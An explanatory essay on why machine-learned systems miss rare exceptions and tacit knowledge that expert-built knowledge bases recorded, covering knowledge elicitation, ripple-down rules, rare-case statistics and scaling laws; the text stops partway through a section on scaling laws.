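# Why machine-learned systems miss rare exceptions and tacit knowledge that expert-built knowledge bases recorded

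## Two ways of putting knowledge into a machine

A program that diagnoses disease, monitors a factory or steers a car needs knowledge of its subject, and programmers have two main ways of supplying it. One is to ask specialists what they know and write down their answers as rules. This produces an expert system, a program that draws conclusions from a knowledge base, which is a store of facts, rules and exceptions. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) applied the term to programs that use substantial knowledge of a specific area of expertise to solve problems. The other way, now the dominant one, is to collect data and fit a model to them. This produces a machine-learned system, in which what the model has learned from the data determines what the program does.

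Suppose a self-driving car comes upon a person lying in the road. To build an expert system for the car, a programmer would question driving instructors, traffic police and accident investigators. Getting specialists to state what they know, by interviewing them, observing them or having them correct cases, is called knowledge elicitation. At some point a police officer may mention people who have collapsed, or cyclists thrown from their bicycles. The programmer then writes a rule that the car must stop if a long, low shape in the lane could be a person. The rule takes effect at once, whether the officer has seen one such case or fifty. If nobody mentions the situation, the car has no rule for it and falls back on whatever rule it has for low objects, perhaps the one for debris.

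To build a machine-learned system, the programmer gathers camera images in which people have marked every pedestrian. Training then adjusts the numbers inside the model in small steps to reduce the training loss, which is usually the average error over all the training examples. Nobody writes anything about people lying down. The model may learn to detect them if the images contain enough correctly marked examples. But if the images show only people standing and walking, the model will detect a person on the ground only if that person looks enough like someone upright. Footage from ordinary driving will contain very few people lying down, because people seldom lie in roads.

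A car may also meet a loose horse, a mattress or a child in a cardboard costume. Situations like these form a long tail, which consists of many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of encounters. If a thousand kinds each turned up once in ten thousand encounters, a developer who ignored each one because it was rare would be ignoring a tenth of what the car meets.

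### Rare cases, exceptions and tacit knowledge

Rare cases, exceptions and tacit knowledge can coincide, but they have different causes and need different remedies. People who complain about what learned systems miss tend not to distinguish between them.

A rare case is a kind of case that makes up a very small share of the data or of the situations that arise in use. It need not be an exception to any rule. A man on stilts at a pedestrian crossing is rare, but the ordinary rule about giving way to people on a crossing still applies to him. The only difficulty is recognizing that he is a person.

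An exception is a case in which a rule that normally holds gives the wrong answer. Exceptions can be very common. Most English verbs form the past tense by adding "-ed", but "be", "have", "do", "go" and "say" do not, and they are among the most frequent verbs in the language. Any large collection of English text contains thousands of examples of "went" and "said", so a model trained on it has plenty of examples to learn from. Organisations' written procedures are also full of common exceptions. *Knowledge Science and Technology* (Gaines, 2000), a review of fifteen years of work on knowledge-based systems, cites an early experiment in encoding an oil company's procedure manual, which found that rules with exceptions were the most natural way to represent its contents. One later method, ripple-down rules, builds the whole knowledge base by having an expert attach exceptions to rules that have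 given wrong answers.

Tacit knowledge, a term from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is what a person can use in practice but cannot readily put into words. An experienced driver slows down because a man at the kerb seems about to step out, but may be unable to explain what gave that impression. Drivers use this skill on every trip through a town, so tacit knowledge need not be rare or involve an exception to a rule. A straightforward interview would not capture it. However, a camera may record the shift of weight that the driver responded to, and a model could learn to use it even though nobody could have described it. Learning from data therefore has an advantage over interviewing experts wherever the data contain what the experts cannot say.

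The person lying in the road is a rare case. He is also an exception if the rules in the knowledge base treat low objects as debris to steer around or straddle, but not if the governing rule is never to drive into a person. Recognising him may also take tacit knowledge, since a driver can often tell at a glance that a heap under a coat is a human being without being able to list the signs. A car that failed to stop for him might have been trained on too few images of such people, followed a rule that lacked a needed exception, or had no means of making the judgement that the driver makes at a glance. More images would help with the first fault but not the second.

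### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

The people who built the early expert systems knew that getting knowledge out of specialists was the hard part. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) drew on more than a decade of such work by his group at Stanford University. He held that a program's power to solve problems came mainly from the specialist's knowledge in it, and only secondarily from how general its reasoning method was. Most of the effort therefore had to go into the knowledge base. Much of what belonged there was private to the expert, who could not share it because "he knows more than he is aware of knowing". But Feigenbaum thought a patient second party, whom he called a knowledge engineer, could bring this knowledge to light by working through many very specific problems with the expert.

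His example was PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disorders from measurements of a patient's breathing. Its knowledge consisted of 55 if-then rules that engineers had drawn from a lung physiologist at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. According to Feigenbaum, no medical textbook of the time recorded these rules. One rule was roughly that if a patient has at least mild airway obstruction and at least a mild defect in passing gas from the lungs to the blood, and two measures of lung volume exceed set limits, then there is strong evidence (0.9 on a scale where 1 means definite) that the obstruction is emphysema.

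The engineers extracted the rules with the help of 100 cases, chosen to span the variety of disease states and include enough good examples of each. A run of 100 consecutive patients would have included mostly common disorders and few examples of the others. When the engineers ran further cases, they found gaps and inconsistencies in the first rules, and wrong diagnoses that followed logically from rules the expert had supplied. These problems sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated him. He and the engineers removed most of them by adding to the rules.

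They then compared PUFF's diagnoses with an expert's on 150 cases that had not been used to build it. Agreement ranged from about 90 to 100 per cent, depending on the disease and on whether the severity had to match exactly or could differ by one degree. This is good evidence that the rules reproduced an expert's ordinary judgement. It is weaker evidence about rare disorders, because overall agreement can be high even if a program fails on a condition that only one or two patients in the sample have. The comparison also measured agreement with the expert, who may have been wrong.

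PUFF took fewer than 50 hours of the expert's time and fewer than 20 person-weeks of the engineers' time, which Feigenbaum presented as surprisingly little. Other projects took more. Bloomfield, of the Open University, wrote that eliciting and representing expert knowledge could typically take months of intensive effort, largely because experts struggle to make explicit in interviews what they undoubtedly know. Feigenbaum had already called the acquisition of domain knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building useful intelligent programs, and "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" became a standard term. *Learning Linear Causal Models* uses a version of the term for all the difficulties of elicitation, including the lack of a human expert to interview for many tasks.

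For some years the difficulty did little to reduce enthusiasm. Gaines recalls that the main international conference on artificial intelligence drew more than 7,500 people to Los Angeles in 1985, and a forecast from that year projected that revenue from expert systems would grow elevenfold by 1990. Bobrow and colleagues warned of unrealistic expectations in 1986. By 2000 the predicted industry had not appeared, and most of the companies in one well-known list of expert-system products no longer existed. The techniques survived under other names, especially in software that lets managers write "business rules" for a company's databases.

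Gaines also quotes an account of a successful expert system from that period, at a fermentation plant of the drug company Eli Lilly. Given the same data, the system reached the same conclusions as a specialist named Phil, and it freed 40 hours of his time each month. The staff called it "Phil in a box". It paged Phil or an assistant whenever it detected a fermentor in trouble or its assessment was uncertain, so people still handled the harder cases.

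### From a shortage of rules to a shortage of data

The obvious way to avoid the bottleneck was to let programs find the rules themselves, and Feigenbaum mentioned the bottleneck in his account of a program that did this. His group's first program, DENDRAL, worked out the structure of molecules from the data of a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules up and measures the fragments. DENDRAL used rules from chemists about how molecules break. A second program, META-DENDRAL, searched for such rules on its own, starting from the measured spectra of molecules of known structure. In some tests it recreated sets of rules that the engineers had earlier obtained from their experts. In the 1970s it also produced knowledge that specialists lacked, finding rules for a family of complex ringed molecules whose behaviour chemists had not completely worked out. A major chemistry journal published these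 rules.

META-DENDRAL began its search with the most general rule possible, loosely that anything may break off from anything, and moved to increasingly specific ones. It abandoned a line of search when no evidence in the data supported it, and it rejected a rule as too specific when it applied to too few of the molecules supplied. This limit is sensible because a pattern found in one or two examples may be a coincidence. But a chemist who had met a single odd molecule, and understood why it broke as it did, could have stated a rule that the program was designed to discard.

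Others used the same approach with more general tools. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, described ID3, a program that uses examples to build a decision tree, a branching series of questions ending in a conclusion. He reported that building knowledge-based systems from examples had already succeeded in several practical applications. Bloomfield used a case study of one such tool, Expert-Ease, to examine the claim that these tools could relieve the bottleneck, and proposed criteria for choosing subjects that suited it. The aim at this stage was still to produce explicit conditions that a person could read, which researchers mostly abandoned in later systems, especially neural networks.

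Not everyone agrees that the change was an improvement. Saba argues in *Did We Just Replace the ‘Knowledge Bottleneck’ With a ‘Data Bottleneck’?*, a post on the blog of the *Communications of the ACM*, that it brought no net gain. He writes that data scientists spend more than half their time collecting, cleaning and preparing data, and almost 80 per cent of it according to some studies, which he does not name. When the results disappoint, he says, they blame the data and begin again. These figures do not establish his conclusion, because a fair comparison between hours spent cleaning data and hours spent on interviews must also count what each produced, and a learned system may handle cases for which no one could have written the rules. Near the end, Saba asks a more relevant question, whether everything we want is in some data distribution at all. Just as an interviewer had to think of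 asking the police officer about people on the ground, someone building a learned system must think of obtaining pictures of them, or be lucky enough to have some already.

*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) contrasts earlier programs, which relied on extensive rules or cases that people had to derive and encode by hand, with today's, which use machine learning to recognise patterns in large bodies of data. Endsley considers machine learning excellent where there is a large set of situations to learn from but "far less capable" in novel situations and edge cases, where she thinks human intelligence does better. She notes that AlphaGo could beat people at the board game Go, but that Go is a highly constrained problem without the variety of the real world. She adds, following Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, that learned systems lack a model of cause and effect with which to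 generalise to new situations.

Endsley made these judgements in an article she submitted in April 2023. Her remark that ChatGPT could only rephrase the information in its database and predict likely next words describes, at most, the systems available to her then. She supports her point about edge cases with examples but reports no measurements. She also compares learned systems with people. Their coping better than a neural network with something new does not show that a 1980s knowledge base would have coped at all.

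According to her article, no distinct rules are apparent in modern systems because developers make them by machine learning, and even the developers often do not know which features of a situation a system relies on. An engineer can search a knowledge base for a rule about people on the ground and see that it is missing. With a trained model, the engineer has to think of such people beforehand, test the model on them, and count the failures.

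### The claim in two parts

The common argument that machine learning discarded valuable knowledge rests on two claims: that expert-built systems held knowledge of rare cases and exceptions, along with some of experts' tacit knowledge, and that machine-learned systems lack it. Either claim could be true without the other. If a police officer supplying the rules never thought of a person in the road, and the cameras supplying the training data never filmed one, both systems will miss such a person.

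PUFF gives the claim about expert systems some support, since its rules were in no textbook and its engineers took care to cover the less common diseases. But gaps in the system surprised its expert, which is a reason not to assume that a knowledge base contained everything its specialists knew. The important question is how much knowledge the elicitation methods could draw out, and with how much effort. The claim about learned systems has to be broken down further, because knowledge can go missing at several points. A case may be absent from the data, or so rare in it that it hardly affects the training loss. The knowledge an expert relies on may also never have been recorded in a form a model could learn from.

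## How interviewing and correcting experts captures exceptions

When an engineer asks a specialist for the rules of a job, the specialist usually gives the ordinary ones first. Exceptions tend to come up later, when a pointed question, a particular case or a program's wrong answer reminds the specialist of them. Methods of knowledge elicitation differ mainly in how they prompt the specialist, and therefore in the knowledge they bring out.

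### What different interviews bring out

In a structured interview, the engineer works through prepared questions. *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems* (Vlaanderen, 1990) gives lists of these questions from an earlier handbook. They cover the problems the system should solve, the subtasks, the important terms and how these relate, and the form a solution takes. Such questions draw out a subject's vocabulary and main rules well, but few are about exceptions, though one is about which situations are likely to impede a solution. Vlaanderen also warned that details the expert wants to mention can easily distract the engineer, but such a detail may be an exception that nobody thought to ask about.

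Interviews work less well when there are no cases or working program to prompt the expert. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, D'Agapeyeff drew on some 2,000 knowledge bases built with his company's software and called such interviews a dubious way to get rules of thumb. He recalled that, late in one project, someone happened to mention "blue widgets". The engineer had never heard of them, although whether the list of transactions was complete was a regular question in such work.

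In a think-aloud session, the specialist describes what he is doing as he solves a case, instead of answering questions, and the engineer analyses the transcript. This may help because, according to Vlaanderen, experts can put some of their knowledge into words only when someone asks about it explicitly or when they are using it. A transcript tends to show the order in which a specialist considers things and the checks he makes before settling on an answer. D'Agapeyeff thought that experts had a nearly inexhaustible supply of such checks but did not routinely volunteer them. He wrote that general practitioners with a full waiting room seem to jump to a diagnosis and then check that it fits, so a program may need few rules to produce the diagnosis and many to check it. An exception can easily take the form of a check, but a transcript contains only what the specialist mentions while solving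 the chosen cases.

In the repertory grid, a technique that comes from the work of the psychologist George Kelly, an interviewer presents three cases and asks a specialist how two of them are alike and differ from the third. The answer supplies an attribute, and the specialist rates all the cases on it. This tends to bring out distinctions that the specialist uses but would not have thought to list. It also reveals gaps, because two cases with the same ratings but different correct answers must differ in some way that the grid leaves out.

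Gaines and Shaw, in *Eliciting Knowledge and Transferring it Effectively to a Knowledge-Based System*, demonstrated a computer program for this kind of interview on the problem of prescribing contact lenses. The expert begins with seven clients and a few obvious attributes. The program derives a simple scheme from them: no lenses for people who produce too few tears, hard lenses for other people with astigmatism, and soft lenses for everyone else. Its diagrams also show that these attributes don't yet distinguish some of the clients. The expert then remembers that age and type of prescription matter, and enters seven more clients. The simple scheme would give lenses to three of them who should have none. One is an older, short-sighted client without astigmatism, and the other two are long-sighted clients with astigmatism who are no longer young. The expert is imaginary, and Gaines and Shaw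 knew the right answers from a published table. The demonstration explains how the method works, but it isn't evidence of how reliably a real optician would remember the three exceptions.

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s, after studying fire commanders. The interviewer starts from a real incident that tested the specialist's skill and goes over it with him several times. The specialist first tells the story, and then the two of them work out the order of events and mark the points where he had to make a judgement. At each point the interviewer asks what he noticed, what else he considered, and what he would have done if some detail had been different. This tends to bring out warning signs and departures from standard procedure, because people remember incidents in which the usual approach failed. But the interviews give a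 skewed picture of how often such incidents happen. A fire officer may describe one strange fire in great detail without knowing whether one fire in fifty or one in five thousand is like it.

The choice of specialist also affects which exceptions an interview captures. D'Agapeyeff warned that managers tend to nominate someone from head office or the research department, who may not know the tricks used by people who do the job. He cited an observation from Britain's National Coal Board that men with long experience of a mine go to extreme lengths to keep dirt out of control units. If anyone has to open a unit, the whole machine may have to be taken out of the mine for cleaning, which people at head office may not fully appreciate.

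Vlaanderen thought that experts could not be expected to cooperate once companies began building systems to replace them. D'Agapeyeff said that experts who volunteered had never, in his experience, refused to share what they knew. His experience may be unusually favourable, because his company sold the software and he admitted that his evidence was mainly anecdotal.

### Exceptions without counts

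Suppose an engineer has written a rule that people with astigmatism and normal tears should have hard lenses, and asks an optician when it would be wrong. The optician replies that it is wrong for long-sighted people who are no longer young. This answer contains a condition and a different conclusion, which are all the engineer needs to write a rule for the exception. The optician doesn't say how many such patients there are, and the rule works without that number.

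*Beyond the Repertory Grid* includes a passage from Kelly saying that people base predictions on how many times something has already happened and how similar those occasions were. He thought the judgement of similarity was the part that usually went wrong, and that it had to come before any counting. An expert who states an exception makes this judgement directly by deciding which patients belong together.

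Gaines and Shaw's program included a learning procedure called Induct, which derives rules from cases. It shows what happens to exceptions when they have to earn their place by repetition. For each possible rule, Induct calculates the probability that a random selection of the same number of cases would have been at least as accurate. The published table has 24 rows, one for each combination of attributes, and in 15 of them the right answer is no lenses. If a rule recommending no lenses covers *s* rows and is right about all of them, the probability is

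(15/24)^*s*

The rule about people with too few tears covers 12 rows, so its probability of arising by chance is about 0.4 per cent. The rule for each of the three exceptions covers only two rows, one with normal tears and one with reduced tears, so its probability is 39 per cent. If Induct accepted only rules with a probability below 5 per cent, a common standard in statistics, it would discard all three exceptions, although they are correct.

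Gaines and Shaw therefore recommended starting with the limit at 100 per cent, so that Induct accepts every rule. They argued that an expert's example is reliable and represents many patients, so one could legitimately enter it several times. Entering the whole table four times would reduce the 39 per cent to about 2 per cent without adding any information. Setting the limit at 100 per cent relies on the expert's assurance instead of repeated entries.

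They also estimated how many cases Induct would need without this help. Five rules could express the whole scheme if general rules could have exceptions, and Induct could recover it from 14 well-chosen cases. With correct cases drawn at random from the table, it needed 90 on average, close to the 91 draws needed on average to see each of 24 equally likely rows at least once. With one irrelevant attribute and errors in 10 per cent of the decisions, the average rose to 1,970. In practice, an exception may be much rarer than one row in 24. If it applied to one patient in a thousand, an engineer collecting cases at random would need a thousand patients, on average, to find one example.

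Relying on an expert's word also has risks, because experts sometimes enter incorrect cases, as Gaines and Shaw noted. They added that a high probability of arising by chance is usually a very good sign that a rule is suspect. But the true exceptions in their table also had a high probability, so someone who knows the subject has to look at the rule and decide whether it is a mistake or a true exception.

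### Ripple-down rules and case 41

Specialists find it easier to recognise an exception than to think of one in advance. D'Agapeyeff's engineers made use of this by running a rough program early and letting it make mistakes in front of the specialist. He found it remarkable that a wrong answer could prompt an expert to state, apparently without thinking, a rule involving factors entirely new to the engineer. *Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980) describes an earlier example of the approach, in which an expert uses a program called TEIRESIAS to trace a wrong conclusion to its source and add a rule that corrects it.

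Compton and Jansen developed ripple-down rules after examining the problems of maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests at the Garvan Institute in Sydney. They concluded that experts justify their decisions in ways that vary with the context, and never report how they reached them. A justification that is accurate in one context can be misleading when an engineer turns it into a general rule. "Never" is a strong conclusion to draw from maintaining one system, but the remedy does not depend on it. With ripple-down rules, experts are asked for a justification only when there is a specific wrong answer to correct, and the resulting rule is used only in that context.

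A knowledge base of this kind is a tree. Each rule can have one rule attached for cases that meet its conditions and another for cases that do not. A case starts at the top and moves down the tree, and its conclusion comes from the last rule whose conditions it met. Gaines and Compton illustrated this in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* with part of the Garvan system, which Compton had rebuilt in this form. The top rule has no conditions and gives diagnosis 00, meaning no thyroid disorder. All the other rules are exceptions to it, or exceptions to exceptions. Each rule's number combines the case that prompted it with the diagnosis it gives, so rule 25.11 came from case 25 and gives diagnosis 11.

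The woman in case 41 has low levels of the thyroid hormone T3 and a low free thyroxine index (FTI), which estimates how much of another thyroid hormone is available to the body. These results satisfy rule 2.32, which would give diagnosis 32. But that rule has an exception, rule 25.11, which gives diagnosis 11 if thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) is high. Her TSH is high, so the program gives diagnosis 11. The expert says the correct diagnosis is 15.

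The program now shows the expert this case beside case 25, the only earlier case that rule 25.11 had diagnosed. These are the entries that matter:

| Entry | Case 25 | Case 41 |
|---|---|---|
| T3 | low | low |
| FTI | low | low |
| TSH | high | high |
| Borderline TSH | missing | high |
| Ovulatory | true | false |
| Sick | false | true |
| Correct diagnosis | 11 | 15 |

The expert has to find a condition that is true of case 41 and false of case 25. He could require all three differences, which would make a narrow rule, or just one or two, which would make a broader one. He chose "sick is true". The new rule, 41.15, gives diagnosis 15 to patients who satisfy rule 25.11 and are sick.

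One case is enough because a single counterexample proves that rule 25.11 is too broad, and the expert, without relying on statistical evidence, then decides how far the correction should extend. A thyroid specialist has reason to choose sickness over the other differences between the two patients, because illness elsewhere in the body can disturb thyroid tests. A learning procedure that had only these two cases would have no basis for that choice, since each difference separates the patients perfectly.

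The tree tests the new rule, 41.15, only on cases that satisfy rule 25.11, so patients diagnosed by any other rule keep their diagnoses. The patient in case 25 also satisfies rule 25.11, but she was not sick, so her diagnosis remains 11. If twenty earlier cases had satisfied rule 25.11, the expert would have needed conditions that excluded all twenty, or another rule to restore any diagnoses that the new rule wrongly changed.

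An expert can also add a rule for cases that fail an existing one. Case 79 had low T3 and a low FTI but no TSH result, so it satisfied rule 2.32, failed rule 25.11 and received diagnosis 32. The expert attached a new rule to the "false" side of rule 25.11. The new rule gives diagnosis 14 if TSH is missing, the record is marked "hypothyroid" and the patient is sick. As with case 41, the addition could change the diagnosis only of patients whose diagnosis had come from one particular rule, here rule 2.32.

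The new rule may still be wrong. If the borderline TSH result was the real reason for diagnosis 15 in case 41, the next sick patient to reach rule 41.15 may get the wrong diagnosis, and the expert will have to add another exception. Gaines and Compton found that the hand-made Garvan rules averaged only 1.3 conditions each, and took this as a sign that experts tended to make the smallest distinction that would separate the cases. Such rules are quick to write but likely to apply beyond the case that prompted them.

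### Adding an attribute that the data lack

Sometimes an expert gives a new case a different diagnosis from an old one, even though the program's records show no difference between them. The expert can then accept the uncertainty, look for missing test results, or add an attribute that distinguishes the two cases. Gaines and Compton pointed out that automatic induction from a database with a fixed set of attributes cannot add such an attribute. A learning procedure can combine the columns of a table in many ways, but it cannot separate two identical rows.

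They reported that an expert added new attributes while building a ripple-down knowledge base for chemical pathology at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. Some were ranges on existing measurements, such as a cut-off within a numerical result, which a learning procedure could have found with enough data. Others were outside the attributes already entered, so no amount of data in the existing columns would have produced them.

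A new attribute is useful only if someone records it for later patients. Suppose the expert attributes a strange result to a medicine that the laboratory form does not mention. A rule about that medicine will work only once the laboratory adds a question about it and doctors answer. Otherwise, the knowledge base will contain the exception, but the program will lack the data to apply it.

### How fast experts can add rules

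GARVAN-ES1 went into routine use in 1984 and produced about 6,000 interpretations a year. It eventually had some 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses, and became difficult to maintain. Compton rebuilt it with about 550 simpler ripple-down rules. Gaines and Compton reported that the effective rate of adding rules rose from about two a day to ten an hour, which would be a fortyfold increase over an eight-hour day. Part of the increase is probably because the first rate comes from developing a new system and the second from rebuilding a familiar one, for which the cases and many of the distinctions already existed.

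Larger figures come from a very large private pathology practice with laboratories in Australia and Asia, where pathologists had built 20 knowledge bases that add comments to laboratory reports. One sample comment is that a patient's cholesterol has stayed high despite treatment, that a larger dose could be considered, and that an underactive thyroid may weaken the drug's effect. *Ripple Down Rules*, a set of slides from the University of New South Wales, where Compton worked, summarises seven of the knowledge bases. These seven had interpreted 6,302,456 cases, and the pathologists had added 16,558 rules in 353 hours, which is 77 seconds per rule and about one rule for every 380 cases. On a web page also titled *Ripple Down Rules*, Compton describes this work as a minor extension of the pathologists' normal duties.

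Both accounts come from proponents of the method, but the figures are based on software logs rather than recollection. They are good evidence that specialists can add thousands of exceptions without an engineer's help, but much weaker evidence that the comments were correct. The slides list an error rate of 0.2 per cent, with 1.3 per cent in brackets and a question mark after the word "error". If the figure depends on pathologists noticing mistakes, it omits any they missed.

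Compton, Peters, Lavers and colleagues (2011), in *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition*, used logs from Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company that sells the method, and found that specialists kept adding knowledge for years. They may have been responding to new tests and treatments, exceptions that had not come up before, or faults in earlier rules.

### Errors, upkeep and brittleness

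Ripple-down rules need only one example of an exception, but that example has to occur, and someone has to notice that the program got it wrong. A condition that affects one patient in a million would appear about six times in the practice's six million cases, and might never appear in a small clinic. An interviewer can record an exception that has not occurred since the project began, provided the specialist thinks of it. Waiting for a mistake is acceptable when a pathologist can correct a faulty comment, but much less so for a self-driving car, whose first mistake could kill a person lying in the road.

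In an ordinary rule base, new exceptions can also disturb old rules. Suppose an engineer adds a rule that the car should ignore dark patches under bridges because they are shadows. The rule looks sensible, but if a man in a dark coat is lying under a bridge, it conflicts with the rule about stopping for long, low shapes, and what the car does depends on which rule takes priority. Gaines and Compton observed that small changes to such systems can have major effects through complex interactions.

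The ripple-down tree prevents such surprises but causes some repetition. An exception attached to one rule has no effect on cases that follow another path, so the expert may have to enter the same knowledge more than once. Even in the small Garvan example, "sick is true" appears as a condition in two places.

The best-known example of the burden of upkeep is XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out how to assemble computers to customers' specifications. The company had earlier tried and failed to write a conventional program for the task. According to Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, and saved Digital an estimated $25 million a year. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that after seven years XCON had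 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or about 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but its rules were becoming harder to change, and Digital developed a new rule language for its successor.

Wright (1993) cited a similar estimate by Digital, that 40 to 50 per cent of XCON's product knowledge changed each year. He thought the most serious drawback to emerge after XCON went into use was the effort of keeping its rules current, consistent and valid. Most of this change probably came from changes in Digital's products, so better interviews at the start would not have prevented it.

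Learned rules can go out of date as well. Gaines and Compton divided ten years of Garvan cases into eight successive groups and used Induct to derive rules from the first. The rules had an error rate of 0.5 per cent on that group, 4.3 per cent on the second, and 14.1 per cent on the fifth. Cases were hardest to predict around 1984, when hospital procedures changed. Both expert-written and learned rules need revision after such changes, though a learning procedure can derive a new set in minutes once there are enough new cases.

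Expert systems have a different problem with cases outside the subject their knowledge base covers. Engineers call these systems brittle because they can perform well within a narrow task and fail abruptly beyond it. Bobrow and colleagues noted that typical expert systems focused sharply on a single task and relied mostly on ready-made problem-solving tactics instead of first principles. The systems' explicit rules often did not specify the limits of the knowledge they contained. Bobrow and colleagues gave Mycin, a program for medical diagnosis and prescription, as a well-known example.

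The Garvan tree shows how such a failure could go unnoticed. It gives diagnosis 00, no thyroid disorder, to any case that satisfies none of the more specific rules. A healthy patient would therefore get the same diagnosis as a patient with a thyroid disorder that nobody had mentioned while the system was being built, and nothing would warn the doctor that the rules didn't cover the second patient's condition.

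*Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes an attempt to make a program detect cases beyond its competence and request help, so that an expert could check the answer and add knowledge where necessary. The program would then depend less on people noticing every mistake. The problem remained open decades after GARVAN-ES1. *Paul Compton's home page*, last updated in December 2024, still listed ripple-down systems that can detect cases outside their competence among the aims of current research.

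## How often rare cases appear in training data and in tests

A machine-learned system usually needs several examples of an exception, where ripple-down rules need one, and its training data may not contain any.

Let a kind of case make up a share *p* of everything a system meets, and let a developer collect *n* examples at random. Each example belongs to some other kind with probability 1 − *p*. If the examples are independent, the probability that the case is absent from all of them is

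(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*np*)

The approximation is close when *p* is small. On average, the developer can expect *np* examples of the case.

Suppose that one encounter in 100,000 involves a person lying in the road, and that the developer collects 100,000 encounters. On average the collection will contain one such person, but the chance that it will contain none is e^(−1), or about 37 per cent. The chance of exactly one is also about 37 per cent, and the chance of two or more is about 26 per cent. The developer would need about 300,000 encounters to reduce the chance of none to 5 per cent.

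The same arithmetic applies to an expert's own experience. A police officer who has attended 5,000 road incidents has a 95 per cent chance of never having dealt with a kind that occurs once in 100,000 incidents. But officers can also pass on strange cases they have only heard about from colleagues.

### Video frames and independent examples

Driving data consist largely of video, in which each frame is nearly a copy of the one before. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of unusual driving scenes from the self-driving company Waymo. Its training clips last 20 seconds and have ten frames a second from each camera. A clip of a man lying in the road would supply 200 frames per camera, but they would all show the same man in the same coat on the same street. The later frames add a little information because the car gets closer and the angle changes, but they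 don't show how other cases look, such as a woman lying under a blanket at night.

This makes a rare case much more likely to be missing from the data. Suppose the developer's 100,000 examples are frames from 500 clips, and one clip in 100,000 shows a person lying down throughout. Now *n* is 500, so the chance that no clip shows such a person is 99.5 per cent. The average number of frames showing such a person is still one, but only because the developer very occasionally gets 200 nearly identical frames at once.

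Unusual scenes are also rare in Waymo's driving logs. An automatic search of logs covering 6,391,012 miles picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1 per cent, as long-tail driving. Human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of that, or roughly 2,000 miles, which is 0.03 per cent of the total. Those 2,000 miles include every kind of unusual scene, from roadworks to furniture on the carriageway, so each kind is rarer still. The figure may be too low, because the search relied on labels from Waymo's own detection software and could overlook a scene if the software had missed the object that made it unusual.

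The share also depends on what counts as unusual. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) describes another long-tail driving collection, which includes night driving because 88 per cent of scenarios take place by day.

### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

A developer rarely knows *p*, especially for cases that nobody has thought of. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, does not require it. The number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by *n*, gives the approximate share of future cases that will belong to kinds not yet seen. If a developer sorts 1,000 objects found on roads into kinds, and 180 kinds appear only once, about 18 per cent of future objects should be of new kinds.

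The estimate works because a kind that appeared once could easily have failed to appear. After *n* examples, a kind with frequency *p* contributes *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* to the expected unseen share. Its chance of appearing exactly once is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), which is almost the same quantity when divided by *n*. Summed over all kinds, this means the developer can estimate the unseen share by dividing the number of kinds seen once by *n*, without knowing any of the frequencies.

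When there is a long tail of rare kinds, a high share of future encounters will involve a kind missing from the data, even if the collection is large. In the following invented example, common kinds make up 70 per cent of encounters, and three groups of rarer kinds make up 10 per cent each. The last two columns show the share of future encounters that would involve a missing kind.

| Number of kinds | Frequency of each kind | Missing after 100,000 examples | Missing after 200,000 examples |
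|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3.68% | 1.35% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.05% | 8.19% |
| All rarer kinds | | 12.73% | 9.54% |

After 100,000 examples, about one future encounter in eight would still be of a kind the system had never seen. Some 12,730 kinds would have appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of that share would also be 12.7 per cent. Doubling the data would cover most of the unseen one-in-100,000 kinds but few of the unseen one-in-a-million kinds, which make up most of what is missing.

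*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) describes the estimate as slightly biased and notes that no estimator of the unseen share can be reliable for every possible distribution. According to *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018), however, the estimate converges on the true share for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions, at almost the best rate any method could achieve.

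In practice, the developer's counting is probably a bigger source of error. A developer who counts frames instead of encounters will record the man in the 20-second clip as a kind seen 200 times, and the estimate will be much too low. Someone also has to decide what counts as a kind. The estimate does not show which kinds are missing or how dangerous they are. Kinds seen only once also matter in Vitaly Feldman's theory of why models memorise examples. Researchers have also applied the Good–Turing estimate to false statements by language models.

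### Scaling laws from Zipf-like frequencies

As developers add training data, a model's average error on new data usually falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. The curve is roughly a power law, so each doubling of the data reduces the error by about the same percentage, not counting any error that more data can't remove. Several theories explain this pattern by how often rare kinds of cases appear in the data.

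Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed an extremely simple learner, which remembers the correct label of every kind it has seen and fails on every other kind. Its expected error is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* over all kinds, which is exactly the share that Good–Turing estimates. Hutter then assumed that frequencies follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies roughly do, so that the *i*-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^(α + 1). The error then falls in proportion to

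*n*^(−β), where β = α/(1 + α)

If α is 1, doubling the data cuts the error by 29 per cent, and halving the error takes four times as much data. If α is 0.24, the tail is heavier, so doubling the data cuts the error by only 13 per cent, and halving the error takes about 36 times as much data. If there is a fixed number of equally common kinds, there is no such tail, and the error falls exponentially as data is added. Real networks can do better than Hutter's learner on unseen kinds, because a network trained on people sitting on kerbs may recognise some people lying beside kerbs.

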